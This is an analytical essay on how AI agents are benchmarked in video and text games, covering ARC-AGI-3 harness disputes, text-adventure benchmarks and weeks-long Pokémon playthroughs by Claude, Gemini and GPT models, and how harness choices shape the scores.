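In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) try to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. In one part of their benchmark, an agent plays *Pokémon Emerald* from the start until it beats the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones on the way. This takes average human players about 82 minutes, compared with a few minutes for an ARC-AGI-3 game. The game keeps running while the agent thinks. The agent sees the screen but also receives the species, levels and health of its own Pokémon as data, so this is not strict raw-screen play.

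Karten and colleagues describe every agent by five features: how the harness represents the game, which tools it provides, what it stores in memory, what feedback it gives, and whether the model has been fine-tuned. Researchers can then hold the harness fixed and vary the model, or hold the model fixed and vary the harness.

In the first experiment, five models used the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash finished fastest, in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but its runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. These differences must come from the models, including how fast they reply.

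Changing the harness had a larger effect. Without one, frontier models completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue loops, which are the usual signs of poor persistence. With general coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, the models did better but lost track of their progress. The same models could finish the route with the purpose-built harness, so a fixed inability to persist did not cause the loops.

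However, the purpose-built harness performs much of the task itself, using a pathfinding program, a knowledge lookup tool, and separate helpers for battles, gym puzzles and checking whether an objective has been met. An agent that reaches the gym with this harness has not shown that its model can find the route. The comparison also changes memory, tools and planning together, so it shows that the combination matters but not which part is responsible.

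Team Heatz, the fastest entry in the 2025 competition, took this further by using a general-purpose language model to divide the route into subgoals and write a script for each. Small specialised networks then learned from the scripts and improved through reinforcement learning. These networks, rather than the language model, played the game, and they finished in 40 minutes.

The 0% result also reflects the models available at the time. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since finished *Pokémon FireRed* with a harness that gave it only the screen image.

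### The dispute over harnesses

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its benchmark, it argued that scores from a harness built for particular games reflect the ingenuity of whoever built the harness. People can solve an unfamiliar game without special preparation, and the foundation thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to as well. To demonstrate the problem, it released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, much as the Brute replayed button presses on Atari.

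The foundation's main evidence comes from an experiment with general harnesses. It hired researchers to build them while they could see only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. The foundation concludes that success with such a harness on known games does not carry over to new ones.

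These two scores support a weaker conclusion, that the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another, since neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the builders had seen. The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 had abilities that its official score of zero did not reflect. The foundation takes this result as proof that neither the text format nor perception of the frame was limiting the model. Both models tested with VISTA later completed BP35 in fewer actions than the human baseline.

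The way some high scores were produced gives stronger support to the foundation's side. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presents a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. The harness scored 98.98% with Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But when a game's score was below 80%, the researchers ran the game again with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the better score. The result partly reflects this procedure and can't be read as the score of one model.

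A special-purpose system can also do well on games its builders have never seen. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using offline software built for the contest. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, scored a similar 70.3% on the standard harness, though the comparison is rough because the two tests use different private games.

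OpenAI argued the opposite in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had looked for the causes of failure by having coding agents compare each model's recorded reasoning with a written strategy for the game. OpenAI's researchers read their newer model's logs in a similar way and noticed that it seemed to work out the game from scratch before every action. The harness was deleting the model's private reasoning after each move and, as the run went on, its oldest moves too.

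The researchers kept the text grids but changed two settings so that the model retained its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Neither setting adds information about ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but the experiment is simple and the change is large.

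ARC Prize then found an even larger effect in its own tests on private games. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one, and the better run cost about $7,000 less. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted harness. This is the best evidence that a bare harness can understate a model's ability, because the settings are general, the games are private and the organisation that ran the test had originally defended the bare harness.

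This could also explain why Astra's standard score was higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). Without private reasoning, a model may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness saves. If so, the standard score depends partly on how much a model writes down.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general settings that every customer can use, provided the tester reports the settings and the cost. He still rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. ARC Prize now publishes standard and adapted scores side by side.

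Publishing scores from both harnesses only helps if readers keep them apart. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapted harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Even a bare harness doesn't fully remove the engineer's influence, because developers can train a model for the benchmark. The foundation suspects this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which use still grids. While solving one of these puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

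Claude Opus 5's jump to 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 raises a similar question. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of the same type, though Witness cannot show what Anthropic trained the model on. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

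## Comparisons with text-only games and text benchmarks

Changing the clock or the harness helps explain why a model fails at a game, but doesn't show whether a text test would have exposed the same failure. People who say that games reveal hidden weaknesses usually compare them with question-and-answer benchmarks, which have no screen and need only one reply per question. If a model answers hard science questions but gets lost in *Link's Awakening*, the cause could be the picture or the length of the task. A long game played entirely in text is a fairer comparison.

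### Adventure games from the 1980s

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 Infocom text adventures, such as *Zork I*. Each game describes places in words, and the player types commands. A game can take a person more than 30 hours and require hundreds of precise actions. The model has no tools, but its prompt contains the full game history. It can enter up to 500 commands and return to any earlier point, much as people reload a saved game.

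Progress is the share of essential checkpoints that the model passes. Each model played both with and without Infocom's official hint booklets, which give graded and often cryptic clues instead of a walkthrough. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Progress without hints (%) | Progress with hints (%) | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 4 |
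| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.2 | 16.1 | 0 |

None of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, finished a game without hints. Giving GPT-5 300 extra commands made little difference, raising its score without hints only to 41.2%. Hints helped far more, so a large part of the difficulty was working out what each puzzle required.

The failures resemble those in screen-based games. As the history grew, models walked in loops, repeated old commands and acted as if they had picked up items they had not. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had typed going up. The game is text-only and those directions were still in the prompt, so neither a misread picture nor a harness deleting old moves can explain the failure.

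### Newly generated text games

Infocom's games are decades old, and models may have seen their solutions in training. *AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate new text games with their own items, recipes and rules. Before using a game, it tests models with multiple-choice questions about the game's world and discards the game if they already know too many of the answers.

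The main test game, *Remnant*, has 18 areas, 83 kinds of object and a main quest with 24 stages. In 500 steps, GPT-5 completed three stages with its whole history in the prompt, while a human player completed nine. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the models tested but also fell short of the human.

GPT-5 learned about the game as it played. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 0.365 before play to 0.713 afterwards, mostly in the first 300 steps. When the agent had no memory of earlier steps, its accuracy fell from 0.339 to 0.322, so the improvement depended on access to earlier play. With its full history, GPT-5 also correctly answered 91.8% of questions about its own past actions.

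An agent that remembers its actions this well but completes only three stages must have some other problem. GPT-5 had picked up only 18 of the 83 kinds of object. Zhang, Wen and colleagues found that agents often ignored anything unrelated to the current goal, including ingredients they would need later, and often failed to return to the main quest after finishing a subgoal. Both are failures of planning. Agents also kept trying to enter areas that were off limits during combat, despite repeated error messages.

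Sometimes an agent overlooked an object listed in the text it had just received and looked for it elsewhere. In a screen-based game, an observer would probably have called this a perception error. Some failures that look visual may therefore be failures to use information the model has already read correctly.

Memory still matters a great deal. Across six generated games, GPT-5 completed an average of 47.7% of the main quest with its full history and 24.1% with only the last few steps. With its full history, it finished all 17 stages of one game in 192 steps but only two of 21 stages in another, so a single long game is a poor measure of general planning ability.

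Learning within one game doesn't guarantee improvement from one attempt to the next. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly, normally ten times per run. Epoch AI encourages them to take notes. Only notes let them keep specific details when the harness condenses the conversation. In July 2026 there was little evidence that the models learned from experience. GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, won many of AFK-Bench's browser games after losing them several times. Each attempt lasted less than a minute, which may make mistakes easier to trace.

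### Do text scores predict game scores?

Several studies compare how different tests rank the same models. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both tests, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

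*lmgame-Bench* compares eight models' scores on its games with their scores on 20 other benchmarks. Scores on *Sokoban*, a box-pushing puzzle, correlate strongly with scores on mathematics and coding tests, and scores on the courtroom game *Ace Attorney* correlate strongly with those on a language test. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) reports the same pattern for *Sokoban*. *lmgame-Bench* leaves *Super Mario Bros.* out of its main analysis because the game's scores vary so much between runs. When the game is included, its correlations with language and coding tests are close to zero or slightly negative.

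The researchers also used a form of factor analysis to try to explain all the scores with a few hidden abilities. The method estimates how much of each ability each model has and how much each test depends on it. They interpret the four abilities it found as language and general knowledge, coding, puzzle-solving, and physical reasoning. *Sokoban* draws mainly on puzzle-solving and physical reasoning, and *Ace Attorney* on language. Other sets of abilities could fit the same scores equally well, so these labels are only one possible interpretation.

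A third analysis predicts each game's ranking from five categories of benchmark. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings is 0.930 for *Sokoban*, 0.295 for *Super Mario Bros.* and 0.248 for *2048*. The *Sokoban* result is weaker evidence than 0.930 suggests, because the formula fits five weights and a constant to only eight models. In an ordinary regression, five irrelevant predictors would on average explain five sevenths of the variation among eight models, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. None of the published weights is negative, which suggests that the analysis allowed only non-negative weights. That restriction would lower the 0.85 somewhat.

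A training experiment in the same paper is better evidence about shared skills, because it changes what the model practices and measures the effect. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on a text version of *Sokoban*. Its success rate on a block-stacking puzzle, with the blocks laid out in a table, rose from 9.0% to 29.5%. Its score on school mathematics problems went from 89.5% to 89.0%, though it had little room to improve, and its score on writing database queries fell. Training on mathematics alone improved *Sokoban* performance little or not at all. Strong models may therefore do well at both *Sokoban* and mathematics without using the same skill for both.

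*AI GameStore* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between its overall game scores and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Its planning scores correlate at 0.82 with a block-stacking test, and its memory scores correlate at 0.70 with a test of long documents. The paper makes no such comparison for coordination in space and time, the ability most specific to real-time games, because the available fixed benchmarks don't measure real-time control.

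*AgentVQA* (2026) uses questions about images to test visual skills that agents need. Its results correlate only moderately (0.59) with those of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, ranks second on AgentVQA and fifth on GPQA-Diamond. But AgentVQA's spatial-planning questions rank 12 models in almost the same order as an interactive benchmark of physical tasks does (a correlation of 0.895). If that result holds more widely, fixed questions about images could rank models much as an interactive test would.

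### Why these correlations are fragile

The number of models limits what a correlation can show, however many questions each model answers. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), which compares toy games with real-world visual tasks, for example, reports its sample size as 25 models rather than 1,400 questions.

Suppose two tests rank seven models identically, except that the top model on one comes last on the other. The other six models each move by one place, so the squared rank differences sum to 36 + 6 = 42 and Spearman's *ρ* falls from 1 to 0.25. With so few models, one badly configured model can make two similar tests look only weakly related. With 25 models, the same change would leave *ρ* at 0.77.

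Correlations based on so few models are very uncertain. For AI GameStore's correlation of 0.70 with seven models, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 0.96. AgentVQA's correlation of 0.895 with 12 models has a narrower interval, about 0.6 to 0.98, but it is one of several pairings the researchers examined. Testing many pairings also produces false positives. Five lmgame-Bench games and 20 benchmarks make 100 pairs, so about five would be significant at the usual 5% level even if none were related.

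Adding more benchmarks doesn't always add independent evidence. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that three of its tests, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, ranked its models identically, so agreement with all three counts as only one confirmation. Floor effects also limit these comparisons. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) left two games out of its correlations because the models' scores were too low, and VideoGameBench's original results would be unusable for the same reason.

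Even a perfect rank correlation would not show that text benchmarks reveal every weakness. All the models could score about 90% on a quiz and about 5% in a game and still be in the same order. The claim about hidden weaknesses is mostly about how far models fall short of people, which a rank correlation does not measure.

### Two models that change places

TextQuests and lmgame-Bench both tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-2025. The table gives the models' text scores, then their scores in games played from screenshots without the supporting harness. TextQuests scores are percentages, and each of the other games has its own point scale.

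| Test | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextQuests, with hints | 37.5 | 60.6 | – |
| TextQuests, without hints | 22.8 | 23.2 | – |
| *Super Mario Bros.* | 1,991 ± 1,019 | 1,025 ± 443 | 987 ± 414 |
| *Sokoban* | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| *Tetris* | 13.0 | 12.3 | 10.2 |
| *2048* | 94.5 | 120.5 | 100.4 |
| *Candy Crush* | 101.0 | 177.3 | 116.5 |
| *Ace Attorney* | 0 | 8 | 0 |

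Gemini is far ahead of GPT-4.1 in the text games with hints, but GPT-4.1 gets almost twice as far in *Super Mario Bros.*, where Gemini does hardly better than random play. This difference might suggest, but doesn't establish, that Gemini has a visual weakness the text games didn't reveal.

The evidence for that is weak. Each *Mario* average comes from three runs, and if the ± figures are standard deviations, the gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. Gemini also leads in four of the other five games, although those games also required reading the screen, and GPT-4.1's lead in *Tetris* is tiny.

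Even if the reversal is real, it could have causes other than perception. Speed is an unlikely cause, because lmgame-Bench pauses its games. The harness is a more likely one. TextQuests gives the model its full history and lets it return to earlier saves, while *Mario* also requires it to turn a decision into well-timed button presses. Image resolution could matter too, since providers resize images differently and two models may not receive the same detail from one screenshot. lmgame-Bench also used a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may differ from the version in TextQuests.

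A convincing case for a visual weakness would need many more runs, and a comparison with the same game supplied as text.

### Which weaknesses need a screen

Text games that last hundreds of steps, and whose later stages depend on earlier ones, reveal failures of planning and persistence that short quizzes hide. Text can also make these failures easier to diagnose. An agent that goes round in circles in *Zork* can't be doing so because it misread a picture, as it might be in *Link's Awakening*.

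Testing for perception errors requires pictures, but not necessarily a game. Still images of mazes and tangled lines also revealed such errors in GPT-5.6 Sol. A game adds evidence about how much these errors matter. For example, the same ARC-AGI-3 puzzles took more than twice as many actions in three dimensions.

All three weaknesses can appear without a running clock. A clock exposes a separate weakness, failure to decide in time, but that can also appear in text, as it did in *The World Won't Wait*. Real-time play from the raw screen is needed only to test perception and speed together, when the model has to read a changing picture and act before the picture is out of date.

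## Long public playthroughs, mainly of Pokémon

Most of the tests described so far end within minutes or hours. Since early 2025, developers have let models play one commercial game for weeks, often on a live stream. They usually choose Pokémon, in which the player explores towns and caves, wins badges from eight gym leaders, and faces four strong trainers called the Elite Four and then the Champion.

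These playthroughs each document a single run in great detail, so they can show that a model got stuck for a week or found its way out, but they seldom show how often this would happen or why. They are also lenient tests, because the games nearly always wait for the player, and a lost battle sends the player back to the last place of healing instead of ending the game. A model that keeps trying therefore gets many chances.

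### Claude Plays Pokémon

David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at *Pokémon Red* in February 2025. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Hershey says the aim was to see how Claude handles very long tasks.

This was never play from the raw screen alone. Hershey published a starter version of the harness, which sends Claude a screenshot and game state read from memory, according to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. The streamed version added a store of notes, a second copy of Claude that criticised them, and several tools, including one for automatic navigation. It also put an overlay on the picture to help Claude interpret the pixel art, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

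Even with this help, Claude read the screen badly. Hershey told Ars Technica that Claude tried to walk into walls "all the time", as quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *AI can't beat Pokémon*. Claude won the third badge, according to the blog post *Claude Plays Pokemon*, but did not finish the game in any of its runs.

Hours of play are a poor measure of reasoning or long-term planning, because a model can play for hours without advancing. When Claude 4 appeared in May 2025, iPhone in Canada's *Anthropic’s Claude 4 AI Plays Pokémon Red Solo for 24 Hours* (2025) presented a day of unaided play as a sign of progress in both. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, written by regular viewers of the stream, reports that Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got no further in the story than 3.7 Sonnet had, although they reached the same point sooner.

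Two places stopped these models for months. One was the Team Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's base where arrow tiles on the floor send the player spinning in one direction. The other was Erika's gym, the fourth in the game, where a small tree blocks the way until the player cuts it down.

### Four days around a gym

Claude Opus 4.5 got past both obstacles in late 2025, but slowly. At Erika's gym it spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling the building. A step is one turn in which the model looks at the screen, reasons and acts. Opus 4.5 correctly identified that it had to cut something to get in, but it tried to walk through walls and to cut through the roof. Eventually it left to do the hideout first, which the game allows. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the right tree almost immediately.

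The model could evidently recognise the tree, although the stall looks like a failure of perception. The viewers saw it walk past the tree while searching for an open path, then spot it minutes later on the way back, when it had stopped searching for one. Something similar happened in the hideout, where the only way forward was over two arrow tiles to the character's left, but Opus 4.5 believed that its goal was to the right. It visited the spot dozens of times, seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five of those visits, and used up about 9,000 steps. At one point it also mistook a plain grey wall for the elevator it was looking for.

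The viewers think the model pays no attention to whatever it treats as irrelevant. The log is consistent with that explanation but isn't enough to confirm it, because nobody tested the same model on the same screens with a different goal.

Memory was a separate problem. Opus 4.5 could follow its own written directions to repeat a route it had taken before, which earlier Claude models rarely managed. But it depended completely on those notes, and one false statement in them could delay the run for days.

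Hershey had also changed the harness by then. It now marked the arrow tiles as obstacles and waited for the character to stop spinning before taking a screenshot. Both changes made the hideout easier, so some of the progress since 3.7 Sonnet may be due to the harness. But not all the changes helped, since Hershey had also removed many of the prompts written specifically for the game.

The rest of the run shows how unevenly Opus 4.5 advanced.

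| Part of the game | Steps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Silph Co. | 29,000 | Long delays at the gym and the hideout |
| Silph Co., an office tower | Just over 50,000 | Ignored the key card it needed |
| Safari Zone | 8,000 | Searched it methodically with the help of notes |
| Mansion on Cinnabar Island | 112,000 | Could not work out which switch moved which barrier |
| Victory Road | Unfinished | Could not find the floor switches |

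In Silph Co., the key card lay on the floor, and the harness labeled such objects in text. But Opus 4.5 had come to treat items on the ground as worthless, and it searched the same floors for weeks before picking up the card for no apparent reason. The run had reached about 230,000 steps when Hershey reset it for the next model.

This is persistence in the everyday sense, since a person would have given up long before. It's much weaker evidence of persistence as these tests define it, which includes changing approach when something fails, because a model that wanders long enough in a game that can't be lost may eventually find the answer by chance.

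### From Opus 4.6 to a finished game

Claude Opus 4.6 started again in February 2026 and reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, a small fraction of what its predecessor needed. It then spent months in this cave, where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, a method that takes much longer in the later puzzles.

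Viewers disagreed about the cause. Some concluded that Opus 4.6 could not see the switches. Others read its reasoning and found that it often described the tile as unusual and sometimes guessed that it was a switch, but usually dismissed it as an item or decoration. At one point it wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the following puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. The same delay can look like a failure of sight, reasoning or memory, depending on which part of the log one reads. Labelling the switches in text and changing nothing else would have helped to separate these explanations.

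Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, more than a year after the project began. It had two new tools, one for enlarging part of the screen and one for saving screenshots for reference, and it could queue longer sequences of button presses. Hershey had also removed some help, including the critic and the hints about how to read the screen image.

Opus 4.7 saw the switches without enlarging the screen, so better vision is a plausible reason for its success. It still spent nearly a day on one puzzle because it didn't keep pushing the boulder left, even though it had noted that the switch was in that direction. After narrowly losing to the Champion, it bought healing items before trying again, the kind of adjustment that earlier models often failed to make.

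Opus 4.7 was also lucky not to have Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave and resets its puzzles. Earlier Claude models had a Pokémon that knew Dig, and they used it when they were confused. Opus 4.7 had thrown away the item that teaches the move to make room in its bag. Nobody has published a run of Opus 4.6 with the newer harness or a second run of Opus 4.7, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the model, the tools or the missing move.

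### Gemini's runs

Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, started a rival stream in 2025 in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Pokémon Blue*, a game nearly identical to *Red*. Gemini finished the game in May. GamesRadar's *Google AI is worse at Pokemon than I was* reports that this first run took 813 hours and that a second, after changes to the harness, took 406.5. SpeedrunBench gives 406.5 hours for two attempts, but that figure seems to cover only the second.

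According to Zhang's own description, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the model received a screenshot with a grid drawn over it each turn, along with the character's position and team details read from the game's memory, and a text map that filled in as Gemini explored. Gemini could pass difficult routes and boulder puzzles to other copies of itself with specialised instructions. Every 25 turns, another copy reviewed the last 100 actions and suggested what to do next, using what it remembered about the game from training. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* notes that Gemini chose when to call its route and puzzle helpers, which suggests that it could at least tell routine situations from hard ones.

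Zhang defends the map by arguing that human players build one in their heads and that the models could not yet do this. The map is a reasonable way to help a model finish a game, but a run that uses it can't show whether the model could have kept track of the layout itself.

*DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble using the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen, despite excellent scores on tests with real-world images. The harness therefore read text from the game's memory, and the post concludes that Gemini didn't need to see the screen.

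DeepMind also noticed what it called "Agent Panic". According to PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*, Gemini tried to get away whenever its team was low on health or moves, and its play seemed to get worse at such times. The observation comes from two runs, and low health tends to coincide with difficult parts of the game, so it doesn't establish that low health caused the poor decisions.

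During the first run, Zhang kept changing the harness and once told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice. Zhang asked viewers not to treat the project as a benchmark, but many people compared the streams anyway. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* notes that Gemini seemed far ahead after about 68,000 actions, while Claude had taken 215,000, but cautions that Gemini's harness gave it more detailed labels and text maps. *Research Notes* reports trials of Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, an OpenAI model, on *Red* with Hershey's basic harness, and also stresses how strongly the results depend on the tools a model gets.

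### Tools that Gemini wrote

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini's next two games. In August 2025, Gemini finished *Yellow Legacy*, a ROM hack of *Pokémon Yellow*, in hard mode, and in November it finished *Pokémon Crystal*. For these runs, Zhang replaced the prepared helpers with general tools that let Gemini write programs, keep notes and define its own helpers.

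In *Yellow Legacy*, Gemini fought the first member of the Elite Four 18 times. It reached the Champion four times and won the last of those fights. Between attempts it kept rewriting the instructions for its battle helper, sometimes cutting them back and starting again. This is better evidence of persistence than circling a gym, because Gemini changed its approach after each failure. It is less clear whether the rewriting caused the win, since 18 attempts also gave Gemini more chances to be lucky.

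One of Gemini's own tools caused a delay of 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. Gemini was trying to reach the Power Plant using Fly, a move that carries the player to a town chosen from a list, and wrote a program to operate the list. To run the program, Gemini had to put the word "tool" in the part of its reply reserved for buttons, but it put "Down" there, so the harness ignored the program and pressed Down. Gemini continued as if the program were working and sent the same request 842 times. The loop ended when the cursor had passed every town and returned to the first. Gemini then determined that Fly cannot reach the Power Plant and walked there.

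The log shows that Gemini made a formatting mistake, the harness didn't report it, and Gemini didn't suspect a problem because it held a false belief about the game. Judged only by a count of repeated actions, the episode would look like an extreme lack of persistence. Explanations as precise as the log's are rare in these playthroughs.

The *Crystal* run allows a better comparison between models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro played with the same harness. The newer model reached similar early points in about half as many turns, using about 60% fewer tokens. They differed most in a lighthouse where the player has to step into a pit to make progress. Gemini 3 Pro at first treated the pits as dangerous, but stepped into one after running out of safer ideas. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop of wrong assumptions and took 16,403 turns to win the Fog Badge. Since the harness was the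 same, the difference must come from the model or from chance, and Karten and colleagues give no repeated runs that would help rule out chance.

In early 2026, Gemini finished *Blue* again with a much simpler harness. Zhang had removed the map, the prepared helpers for routes and boulders, and the data on which tiles the character could walk on, though Gemini could still write Python programs to find routes. By then Gemini had about as little help as Claude, and it no longer needed the elaborate harness of 2025 to finish the game.

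### Steps, hours and button presses

OpenAI's models appeared on a third stream. GPT-5 finished *Red* in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. Each step is one turn taken by the model and can include many button presses. The article wrongly describes the steps as ones walked by the character and also treats them as a measure of time.

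*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* gives both steps and hours for three other runs, so readers can calculate the average time per step.

| Run | Game | Steps | Hours | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | *Blue* | 106,505 | 813 | 27 |
| GPT-5.1 | *Crystal* | 9,454 | 108 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, unfinished | *Red* | 48,854 | Over 300 | At least 22 |

GPT-5.1 took longer over each step but needed far fewer of them, in a longer game. The number of steps also depends on the harness, so these results don't show that it played eleven times as well as Gemini. If the character has to walk six tiles and press A to open a door, this takes seven steps with a harness that accepts one button per turn. It can take one or two with a harness that accepts a list of buttons or walks to a chosen tile by itself. At 30 seconds per turn, the time falls from three and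 a half minutes to perhaps half a minute, although the model has made no better decisions.

Hours also depend on the speed of the provider's servers and on how long the harness waits for animations. Button presses avoid both problems, which is why Karten and colleagues use them. A turn that sends A, A and Down counts as three presses. But presses leave out thinking time and cost, and they still depend on the game. Counting presses instead of steps can also reverse a result. Opus 4.7 could queue more presses per turn than Opus 4.6, and at least one viewer suspected that it used more presses to make the same progress, even though it used fewer steps.

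Two models playing the same game are hard to compare if their harnesses differ. Gemini 3 Pro took about 424 hours to finish *Crystal*, roughly four times as long as GPT-5.1. *Insights* credits the success of harnesses like GPT-5.1's to a map that fills in as the model explores, prompts to explore everything first, a route-finding helper and markers the model can place on the map. The fourfold difference could come from the models, these aids or the speed of the replies. Running every model on one harness would resolve much of this uncertainty, but each developer had free access to only one company's models, and a full game is expensive.

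### Automating the work on the harness

A person helped Gemini to its early wins by watching it fail and improving the harness. Karten and colleagues tested whether a model could do that job too. In their system, also named Continual Harness, a model plays for a while, then the same model, in a second role called the Refiner, reads the recent log and looks for loops, failed tool calls and goals on which the agent has made no progress. The Refiner then edits the agent's instructions, helpers, stored programs and notes, and the game continues from where it stopped.

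The researchers compared this with a minimal harness without notes, helpers or stored programs. Both harnesses supply the screen and a text map of the tiles around the character. The map comes from the game's memory and includes a few tiles just off screen, so the models aren't playing strictly from the raw screen. The goal in *Pokémon Emerald* was to pass 31 milestones, ending with the third gym. Each model had 24 hours for this stretch, which takes a fast human speedrunner about an hour. The table gives median results from at least three runs.

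| Model | Minimal harness | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130, starting from scratch |
| Gemini Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42, starting with tools from an earlier run |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13%, at similar or higher cost |

The strongest model played more efficiently with tools it had made itself. Its route-finding programs at first produced paths almost 50% longer than the shortest possible, but soon came within 10% of it. A richer harness does not help every model, since the weakest one did worse with it. Even the strongest model wasted much of its effort, since it never ran most of the programs it wrote and seldom looked up most of its notes.

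The 98% in the minimal harness contrasts with the earlier PokéAgent experiments, where frontier models without a harness covered effectively none of the much shorter route to the first gym. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, and the text map could explain the rest, but neither set of experiments separates the two effects.

Karten and colleagues also trained Gemma-4, an open model, on its own play of *Red*, with Gemini 3.1 Pro correcting its weaker decisions. Before training, the model never got past the milestone where it started. Afterwards it passed several milestones, though only in the game it had practised.

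### FireRed from screenshots alone

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Red*, using only raw screenshots. The harness supplied no maps, navigation aids or game state, and a time-lapse shows the whole run. As described, the model played an entire long game strictly from the raw screen, which had not happened in any Claude Plays Pokémon run.

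Anthropic did not publish how many steps, hours or attempts Fable 5 took, or the cost. It also did not explain what the model could remember between turns, a factor that made a large difference in ARC-AGI-3. Two harnesses that are both "vision-only" can produce very different results.

Anthropic adds that earlier Claude models struggled with *FireRed* even when they had extra tools. Without details of those runs, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement is due to vision. Fable 5 also can't be compared directly with the models that got stuck in *Red*. *FireRed* runs on a newer console with a screen of 240 by 160 pixels instead of 160 by 144, and its graphics are more detailed, which may make objects easier to recognise.

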